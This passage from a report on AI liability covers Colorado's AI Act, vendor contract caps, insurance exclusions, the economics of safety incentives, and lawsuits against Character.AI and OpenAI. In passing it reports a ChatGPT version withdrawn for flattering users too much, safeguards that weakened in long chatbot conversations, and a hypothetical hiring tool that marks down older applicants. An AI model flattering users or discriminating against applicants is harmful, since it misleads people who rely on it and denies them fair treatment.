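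Congress has so far not overridden these laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that criticized Colorado's law by name and told the Justice Department to form a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. A federal bill to override the state laws was still in committee in June 2026, according to Tech Times' *Colorado's AI Law Takes Effect June 30* (2026).

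*Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (Sequeira, 2026) describes a July proposal by the administration that singled out Colorado's ban on "algorithmic discrimination," which the state legislature had repealed two months earlier. Colorado's new Act is harder to target because it doesn't use that term and relies on ordinary discrimination law.

The litigation has not stopped Colorado's new law either. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued over the 2024 Act in April 2026. Mills described enforcement as suspended because of that suit, but the suit challenged the old law. On November 20, *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) still gave January 1, 2027 as the new law's start date.

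In August the Justice Department also backed xAI's challenge to a Minnesota law against software that generates fake nude images (Constantin, 2026, *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*). The judge refused to block the law on September 4, and xAI appealed. The judge's main reasons, according to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*, were that xAI had waited about three months to sue and had not shown irreparable harm. The case is mainly about free speech and offers little guidance on whether a state may divide the cost of a discrimination judgment.

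If Congress overrode Colorado's Act, the clerk might lose less than the hospital. Her claim comes from the state's general discrimination law, which a federal statute aimed at AI laws might well leave in place. The ban on indemnities would probably end, and vendors could again ask customers to indemnify them.

### What developers' contracts promise

The $50,000 cap in the example is based on a common contract term. OpenAI's business terms of November 2023 limited its total liability to what the customer had paid in the previous twelve months. Anthropic's commercial terms in 2025 set the same limit. Both companies supplied their services "as is," without promising that the output would be accurate or suitable for any particular purpose.

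Each company promised to defend customers only against claims that its service infringed someone's intellectual property, which would not help a customer accused of age discrimination. Customers, in turn, had to indemnify OpenAI for claims arising from the applications they built and from use that broke its rules.

OpenAI's usage policies of October 2025 forbade customers to automate high-stakes decisions in areas such as employment without human review. Suppose the clerk's vendor built its tool on an OpenAI model and let hospitals reject people automatically. If the clerk sued OpenAI, the company could cite the ban and ask the vendor to cover its costs. In Colorado, OpenAI could also argue that it never intended or contracted for that use.

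Caps also limit what the vendor can recover from the model's developer. If the vendor had paid the developer $30,000 over the past year, it could recover at most that amount under such terms, even if a flaw in the model had caused all of the vendor's $600,000 share. The hospital has no contract with the developer.

These are standard terms, the starting point for negotiations. A large hospital group can often get a higher cap or an exception for particular kinds of claim, but a small clinic that clicks "accept" cannot. Most negotiated agreements are private, so it is hard to tell how often customers get such changes.

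Contracts matter even more for federal claims, because federal law gives a losing employer little help in recovering part of the loss from others. In *Northwest Airlines v. Transport Workers Union* (1981), an airline that owed back pay to female cabin attendants sought a share of the money from the unions that had negotiated the unequal wages. The Supreme Court held that neither Title VII nor the Equal Pay Act gave the airline a right to that contribution. So a hospital that pays a whole Title VII judgment may be able to recover from the vendor only what their contract allows.

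Even a vendor's promise to indemnify a hospital in full may be unenforceable. In *Equal Rights Center v. Niles Bolton Associates* (2010), the owner of apartment buildings that were inaccessible to disabled people tried to recover the cost from its architect. The Fourth Circuit held that federal housing and disability law barred the claim, because an owner that could pass on its entire liability would have less reason to comply. The decision does not rule out a clause that covers only the vendor's own fault, since the owner had tried to shift all of the loss.

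### AI exclusions in insurance policies

Insurers began excluding AI-related claims from some policies in 2026. Verisk, whose ISO unit drafts standard forms for much of the American insurance industry, released three optional exclusions for generative AI that took effect that January. They apply to general liability policies, the basic cover that most businesses carry. The broadest removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury," a category that includes defamation. Another removes cover only for personal and advertising injury, and the third applies to a business's products and completed work.

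These exclusions matter much more for chatbots than for hiring tools. A company facing a claim over a death, like the Raine family's, or over an invented accusation, like Mark Walters's, might first seek cover under its general liability policy. The hospital would not expect that policy to pay the clerk, because general liability policies usually exclude employment claims already. The forms also define generative AI by its ability to create content or responses. A screening tool built on a language model probably fits that definition, but an older statistical model that only produces a number may not.

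An exclusion from the insurer W.R. Berkley is a bigger threat to vendors. It removes cover for claims based on any actual or alleged use, deployment or development of AI by anyone. Berkley wrote it for policies that include errors and omissions cover, which software companies rely on when a customer or third party says their product performed badly. A policy with that exclusion would not cover most of a screening vendor's business.

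It is unclear how many policies now contain such terms. Insurers file forms with state regulators before using them, and some insurers never use the forms they file. The *Financial Times* reported in November 2025 that AIG, Great American and Berkley had sought permission for AI exclusions, but AIG said it had no plans to introduce its own.

The hospital's best protection is employment practices insurance, which normally covers discrimination claims by applicants as well as employees. With both this insurance and errors and omissions insurance, the policy that applies is usually the one in force when the claim is made, not when the harm happened. If the hospital's insurer adds an AI exclusion at the 2027 renewal and the clerk sues in 2028 over a rejection in 2026, the hospital may not be covered, even though its policy had no such exclusion when it rejected her.

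Specialist insurers have started to sell the AI cover that other insurers are removing. Munich Re has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018, and in 2025 the Canadian company Armilla launched a policy with underwriters at Lloyd's of London for losses from AI tools that perform worse than expected. Such a policy suits a chatbot whose accuracy falls from 95% to 85%. It fits the clerk's case badly, because a tool that marked down older applicants from its first day has not got worse. Vendors that want cover for discrimination have to check that the policy names it.

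The size of the policy also limits how much insurance can pay. If a vendor with $10 million of cover lost a case brought by 15,000 people, about the number who have joined the age discrimination collective action against Workday, the insurance would come to roughly $667 each. Many such policies also deduct legal costs from the same limit, which would leave less for the claimants.

Colorado's ban on indemnities still lets anyone buy insurance and claim on it, which may give companies a way around the ban. The hospital could require the vendor to add the hospital to the vendor's policy, so that the vendor's insurer, rather than the vendor, covers the hospital's fault. Colorado's construction statute expressly restricts this arrangement, but the AI statute does not. A hospital with enough bargaining power will probably ask to be added.

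## Whether liability makes companies invest more in safety

A vendor that expects to pay for its tool's mistakes has a financial reason to prevent them, so liability rules may affect how many losses occur as well as who pays for them. Economists have worked out this theory in detail, but the best evidence, which comes from aircraft, cars and medical devices, is mixed. For AI companies, the evidence so far is little more than a record of when events happened.

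### When a fix is worth its cost

In *Liability for Accidents* (2005), the economist Steven Shavell assumes that a company that must pay for all the harm it causes will minimize x + p(x)h, where x is its spending on care, p(x) is the probability of an accident at that level of care, and h is the harm. That sum is also the total cost to society, so the company chooses the level of care that is best for everyone. It takes a precaution whenever the precaution costs less than the expected harm it prevents.

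Suppose the payroll clerk's vendor has 100 customers like the hospital. Its tool marks down older applicants and causes $80,000 of expected harm at each customer, or $8 million in all. The vendor could spend $2 million on a fix that would prevent $50,000 of that harm at each customer, or $5 million in all.

| Who pays for the harm | Vendor's gain from the $2 million fix | Does it fix the tool? |
|---|---|---|
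| Vendor pays for all of it | $5 million | Yes |
| Deployers pay, and can see which tools are better | $3 million, if each pays $30,000 more | Yes |
| Deployers pay, but cannot see which tools are better | $0 | No |
| Vendor pays, but only for 30% of it | $1.5 million | No |

In the second row, the fix saves each hospital $50,000 in liability, so a hospital that pays $30,000 more for the tool is still $20,000 ahead. In the third row, a hospital cannot tell a fixed tool from an unfixed one, so it has no reason to pay extra. Shavell gets the same result for a market in which buyers know the average risk of a product but not the risk of each company's version. No company in that market takes care, because it could not charge more for a safer product.

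Hiring tools look more like the third row, because a hospital can seldom judge the ratings itself. It could ask the vendor to promise to cover any losses from bias, which would give the vendor a reason to fix the tool unless the contract caps the payout at a year's fees.

The last row is probably the most realistic for rejected job applicants, who seldom learn that software scored them. The fix would pay for itself only if at least 40% of the harm led to successful claims. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion with a model in which deployers decide how carefully to check AI output. Their checking falls toward zero as the share of the harm they must pay for approaches zero.

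Courts could in theory make up for harm that never leads to a successful claim by awarding larger damages. If 30% of the harm leads to successful claims, damages of about 3.3 times the harm in those claims would restore the full incentive to invest in safety. American discrimination law instead limits awards, so someone who proves only disparate impact under Title VII can recover lost pay but not punitive damages or compensation for distress.

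A negligence rule might give the vendor a stronger incentive to make the fix than strict liability does. At a 30% success rate under strict liability, the vendor expects to pay $2.4 million without the fix and $900,000 with it, a saving of $1.5 million. Under a negligence rule, if the courts accepted the fix as reasonable care, a vendor that made it would owe nothing and save the whole $2.4 million. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell 1986) makes this argument about companies that are too poor to pay for all the harm they cause. The negligence rule has this effect only if the plaintiff can prove that the fix was available.

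### When the deployer must also take care

The hospital can also prevent some of the harm. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) points out that users know best how they will use a system but may not know about weaknesses its makers found. Suppose that, after the fix, the hospital could prevent another $20,000 of harm by spending $5,000 to check the system's settings and results.

The hospital gains nothing by checking if the vendor pays the full cost, and the vendor gains nothing by fixing the tool if the hospital pays it all and can't judge the tool's quality. Splitting the cost in fixed shares doesn't necessarily make both of them act. If the vendor pays 30% and the hospital 70%, the hospital saves $14,000 by checking and does so, but the vendor would save only $1.5 million by fixing the tool, so it doesn't.

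Dividing the loss by fault works better, because a company that skips a reasonable precaution then pays for the resulting harm. Shavell shows that this can lead both sides to take the right amount of care if courts set the standards correctly. Colorado's rule of relative fault is close to this in principle. The same reasoning applies to the company that trained the underlying model. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) warns that any party that could have reduced the harm but faces no liability has an incentive to invest too little in safety.

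*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) puts less weight on who is liable. In its economic model, one developer supplies a language model to several competing businesses, which bear the cost of any accidents. Competition leads the businesses to spend more on safety than would maximize the industry's profits. The developer may spend too little, because its fees capture only part of what a safer language model is worth to the businesses. Making the developer liable as well changes little, because it can recover the cost through its fees.

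That result depends on customers knowing how safe the AI model is when they negotiate the fee, which puts them in the second row of the table. The accident costs in the analysis are also limited to those the businesses bear, such as penalties and lost reputation. If a rejected applicant never finds out what happened, nobody takes her loss into account.

### Companies that cannot pay

A company can't pay more in damages than it has. In Shavell's example, someone with $30,000 treats a possible $100,000 judgment as if it were a $30,000 judgment. He calls such a person "judgment proof."

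Whether a vendor fixes the tool can therefore depend on its assets. Suppose the $5 million of preventable harm takes the form of a 10% chance of a single $50 million judgment. A vendor with $60 million in assets expects to lose $5 million, so it pays for the fix. A start-up with $10 million can lose no more than that, so its expected loss is only $1 million and it won't spend $2 million on the fix. Any vendor with less than $20 million in assets would leave the tool as it is.

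Character.AI, the chatbot company that Megan Garcia sued over her son's death, filed for bankruptcy on October 12, 2026. In a court filing quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026), the company blamed its high costs, "coupled with potential litigation related liabilities and regulatory engagement." CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* quotes its chief executive on "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds." Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney* reports debts of more than $50 million and emphasizes development costs. By the company's own account, the lawsuits contributed to the bankruptcy, but the company might well have failed without them.

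In early December, the company announced a bid of more than $32 million for its platform, subject to court approval. The bid is less than the company's reported debts, so people with claims against it may have to share what is left with other creditors. A buyer can also often acquire a bankrupt business free of older claims. State attorneys general told the court in October that any sale must address child safety, age checks and privacy (Bot Mutiny, *Character.AI Bankruptcy*, 2026).

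Shavell's argument concerns what a company's owners expect before anyone is hurt, so the bankruptcy doesn't show that Character.AI took too little care. Google's deal with the company in August 2024, two months before Garcia sued, is more relevant. Google agreed to license Character.AI's technology, hire its founders and buy out its investors, in a deal reportedly worth $2.7 billion. Investors who have already taken their money out have much less to lose from a later judgment against the company. Garcia also sued Google and the founders, which is one way for a plaintiff to address this problem.

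### Insurance, testing and lawyers

Insurance can make the incentive stronger or weaker, depending on what the insurer can observe. Suppose the vendor is liable for all $8 million of expected harm and insures against it. If the insurer can verify the fix, it will reduce the premium by about $5 million once the vendor has made it, so the vendor goes ahead. Otherwise the insurer has to charge the same premium either way, and the vendor saves nothing by making the fix.

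Governments sometimes require insurance so that injured people can collect from companies with few assets. *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance* (Shavell 2005) finds that this requirement tends to make companies more careful if insurers can observe how much care they take, and less careful if insurers can't. An insurer should be able to check a résumé-screening tool for age bias fairly easily, by submitting pairs of résumés that differ only in graduation year and comparing the ratings. But insurers that exclude all AI claims have no reason to run such tests.

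Liability can also discourage the vendor from testing its own tool. Suppose a bias test costs $100,000. Without the test, 30% of the harm leads to successful claims, and the vendor expects to pay $2.4 million. If the vendor tests, finds the flaw and does nothing, plaintiffs may obtain the results. The share might then rise to 80%, and the expected payout to $6.4 million. Testing and fixing the flaw would cost $3 million in total, including $900,000 in expected claims for the remaining harm, so the vendor saves $600,000 by not testing.

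In *USA Trends and Developments*, Ulmer, Phillips and Walton (2026), who defend companies in product cases, describe a hypothetical AI app. Its safety features are off by default because the company found in its own data that visible safeguards reduce engagement. After someone is seriously hurt, the plaintiffs obtain those data and the engineers' discussions, and use them to argue that the company could have designed the app differently. A company that fears such a lawsuit might leave the safeguards on, or it might keep fewer written records.

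If the vendor can keep its tests confidential, as Workday has been allowed to do, it can test without that risk. But it has little reason to fix any flaw it finds, because leaving the flaw in place still costs it only $2.4 million plus the price of the test. A rule that penalizes vendors for not testing would work better. If lawsuits over untested tools succeeded at the 80% rate, the vendor would test its tool and fix it.

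The vendor could also spend money on lawyers instead of engineers. Suppose plaintiffs would normally recover 60% of the harm. The vendor would then pay $4.8 million if it did nothing and $3.8 million if it fixed the tool. But if $1 million of legal work would cut the recovery rate to 30%, defending the flawed tool would cost $3.4 million in total, less than either. So when liability makes a company spend more, that doesn't show that anyone is safer.

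### Aircraft, cars and vaccines

Polinsky and Shavell argue in *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability* (2010) that product liability is often not worth what it costs. Customers avoid products they think are dangerous, and regulators already set standards for many products, so only the safety that lawsuits add should count as a benefit. The two sides together spend more than a dollar on legal expenses for every dollar that victims receive.

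They review studies of three industries:

- **Small aircraft.** Manufacturers' liability and defense costs rose from $24 million in 1976 to $210 million in 1986. The rate of fatal accidents had been falling for decades and fell more slowly after strict liability took hold.
- **Cars.** John Graham looked for an effect of liability on deaths between 1950 and 1988 and found essentially none. In his five case studies of particular defects, he concluded that publicity and regulators would eventually have brought about the same improvements, though lawsuits may have hastened some of them.
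- **The vaccine against diphtheria, whooping cough and tetanus.** Lawsuits against its makers rose from an average of 2 a year in 1978–1980 to 217 a year in 1985–1987. The vaccine stayed essentially the same.

These studies make it unlikely that liability had a large effect on safety in those industries, but they can't rule out a modest one. They mostly compare trends over time, and nobody knows how many accidents there would have been without the lawsuits. The vaccine may also have stayed the same because its makers had no safer version ready to sell.

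The argument is much weaker for hiring software. Polinsky and Shavell say the case for liability is stronger when the victims are strangers to the company, such as fishermen harmed by an oil spill, because strangers can't punish it by taking their business elsewhere. The clerk is a stranger in this sense, because the hospital chose the vendor and she can hardly refuse to apply through its software if she wants the job. Regulation is also far weaker than it is for cars or drugs, as New York City's few bias audits suggest. The argument applies better to OpenAI, because the people who use its chatbot are its customers, but a 14-year-old may not be a good judge of the risks.

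### Research spending and medical devices

The economists Kip Viscusi and Michael Moore tested a warning companies often make, that liability will stop them from developing new products. They compared what large American manufacturers paid for liability in the 1980s with what those companies spent on research and development. At the average level of liability costs, liability appeared to raise research spending by 15%. At low to moderate liability costs, companies with higher costs did more research relative to their size, but the relationship reversed at very high costs.

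The study doesn't show what caused the difference, because companies that make complicated products may both face more lawsuits and do more research. It also measured all research, not only safety research. In a later article, *Does Product Liability Make Us Safer?*, Viscusi concludes that product liability law often has adverse consequences.

Later work on medical devices measures safety more directly. *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation* (Galasso and Luo, 2024) followed 45 leading device companies from 1995 to 2020. A company was about 40% less likely to apply for approval of a new device of a given type while it was defending a major group of lawsuits over that type. This litigation lasted about seven years on average, and applications recovered soon after it ended. The litigation did not affect the companies' other devices, and their patenting did not slow down.

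The devices that companies introduced during and after the lawsuits were safer than earlier ones, judging by the share of problem reports that involved deaths or injuries. This is probably the best evidence that lawsuits can improve safety, though the improvement comes after a long delay. The legal process itself may cause some of that delay. A company that redesigns a product during a lawsuit may give the plaintiffs evidence that the original was defective, and lawyers advise their clients to be careful about making such changes. A vendor would have the same worry about removing a biased feature while applicants are suing over it.

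### When suppliers withdraw

Liability did much more damage in the market for medical implants. Vitek, a small company that made jaw implants, went bankrupt in 1990 after its product failed. Patients then sued DuPont, which had supplied the polymer, and silicone suppliers faced similar suits over breast implants. Large suppliers decided that selling materials to implant makers was not worth the risk, and many stopped.

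*When does product liability risk chill innovation?* (Galasso and Luo, 2019) compared patents for implants, excluding jaw and breast implants, with patents for other medical devices from 1985 to 1995. Implant patenting fell by 36% relative to the other devices after 1990. It fell less among foreign companies, which could more easily buy from foreign suppliers, suggesting that the shortage of materials caused much of the decline. The suppliers' own patenting hardly changed, because implants were a small part of their business. The published version (Galasso and Luo, 2022) reported the same pattern.

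Congress responded in 1998 by exempting material suppliers from liability if they took no part in designing or producing the implants. Implant patenting recovered over the following years. DuPont eventually won nearly all of the cases against it, but it reportedly spent more than $40 million on legal defense, which did not make implants safer.

Galasso and Luo suggest that AI could face a similar problem, because a few large suppliers sell a general-purpose input to many start-ups that might go bankrupt if sued. The comparison fits a developer that sells model access to the clerk's vendor on standard terms. The developer may earn a tiny part of its revenue from hiring, and it knows little about how the vendor turns the model's output into a rating. If each customer brought a serious risk of a lawsuit, the developer might forbid the use of its model in hiring.

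But an AI developer can do more to prevent harm than DuPont, which had no practical way to redesign a jaw implant. A developer can retrain its model, test it on résumés and cut off a customer that misuses it, and any improvement to the model reaches every business that uses it. A complete exemption like the one in the 1998 law would therefore give up more safety in AI than it did in implants. A developer leaving the market might also do less damage, because a vendor can often switch to another model or run one that anyone can download.

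Colorado's exception for developers that didn't know their model was part of a decision tool seems a sensible compromise, but it could lead developers to avoid finding out how customers use their models.

### What AI companies changed after lawsuits

Character.AI announced new protections for minors on October 22, 2024, the day Garcia sued. On December 12, three days after two Texas families also sued, the company said it had built a separate model for teenagers. On October 29, 2025, it announced that by November 25 it would stop people under 18 from having open-ended conversations with its characters.

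The timing of the first two announcements makes it likely that the lawsuits affected at least when the company acted. The company could hardly have developed a new model in three days, so that work must have begun earlier. The ban on open-ended conversations, the most costly change, had several possible causes. The Federal Trade Commission had demanded information from Character.AI, OpenAI and other chatbot companies in September 2025. California had passed a law on companion chatbots in October, and the day before the announcement, US senators had introduced a bill to keep minors off such products.

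OpenAI also made safety changes after it was sued. On August 26, 2025, the day Adam Raine's parents filed their lawsuit, the company acknowledged in a statement that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations. It introduced parental controls on September 29. In October it said that, in its own tests, an update had reduced inadequate responses in sensitive mental health conversations by 65% to 80%.

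But on August 4, before the Raine suit, OpenAI had already announced reminders to take breaks. In April, after users complained, it had withdrawn a version of ChatGPT that flattered them too much. Reputation matters to a company with hundreds of millions of customers. Lawsuits also create bad publicity, so it is hard to separate the fear of paying damages from the fear of losing users.

Among companies whose systems affect decisions about people, the clearest changes came from settlements. SafeRent agreed to limit its scores for tenants with housing vouchers. In 2022 Meta settled a federal housing discrimination case by agreeing to drop an advertising tool and build a system to reduce differences by sex and race in who saw housing ads. Its penalty was only $115,054, the most the statute allowed, so it can't have been the main reason for the change. A settlement can require a particular fix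 even when the expected damages are too small to justify its cost.

Other changes have weaker links to liability. HireVue, which sells software for video interviews, said in January 2021 that it had stopped analyzing applicants' faces. A privacy group had complained to the Federal Trade Commission in 2019, but HireVue said its research showed that the feature no longer added much. Workday announced outside accreditation of its AI governance in June 2025, a month after Judge Lin allowed notice of the lawsuit to be sent to other applicants. The accreditation covered how the company manages AI risks, not whether its tool rates older people lower. Since Workday's bias tests are confidential, outsiders can't tell whether the lawsuit has changed them.

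### Whether liability would slow useful products

When the European Union revised its product liability rules, business groups objected mainly that the changes would hurt innovation. In the United States, the similar objection is that agency liability would paralyze companies that sell software by subscription. Chang replies that staffing agencies and recruiters have faced liability for decades and still exist, that agency liability would not cover vendors that only supply tools, and that vendors and employers can divide the risk by contract.

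The comparison with staffing agencies is only partly reassuring. A biased recruiter affects the people whose files he reads, while one flaw in a popular tool can affect millions of applicants at once, which makes a ruinous judgment more likely. Contracts can also remove the incentive to invest in safety that liability is meant to create. If every hospital agrees to cover the vendor's losses, the vendor is in the situation described in the third row of the table and has no reason to pay for the fix.

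Slowing a product's adoption can be a good result. After the fix, the tool still causes $30,000 of harm at each hospital. If one hospital gains only $20,000 from using it, after paying for it, stopping would be better overall. Liability adds the harm to the tool's price, which gives that hospital a reason to stop.

The stronger objection is that liability also adds legal costs. If each dollar of compensation requires another dollar in legal expenses, full liability would add $60,000 to the price instead of $30,000. A hospital that gains $45,000 from the tool would then give it up, even though its gain exceeds the $30,000 harm. This is a good reason to make claims cheaper to resolve, for example through standard disclosure of ratings and ages, but a weaker reason to exempt vendors, because the applicants would then bear the whole $30,000.

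### Data that would settle the matter

The most useful data would show whether tools become fairer when their makers face more liability. For hiring software, researchers could compare how often a tool gives good ratings to older and younger applicants for the same jobs, before and after a legal change such as California's rule on employers' agents or Colorado's division of fault.

To measure the effect of Colorado's law, researchers would do better to compare vendors that do a lot of business in Colorado with vendors that do little than to compare Colorado employers with Utah employers. A vendor that sells the same model everywhere will probably fix it for customers in every state or in none, so comparing employers could show no difference even if the law worked. For chatbots, researchers could put the same test conversations to each version of a model and see whether the answers improved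 faster after a lawsuit than before it.

Companies' internal records would help explain any improvement. A lawsuit probably led to a safety feature if managers had rejected the feature as too expensive and then approved it a week after the complaint arrived, but probably didn't if engineers had already scheduled its release six months before the suit. Separate budgets for testing, product changes and outside lawyers would show how much companies spent on each. Researchers would also need to count the products that companies withdrew or never released, and find out whether those products would have done more good than harm.
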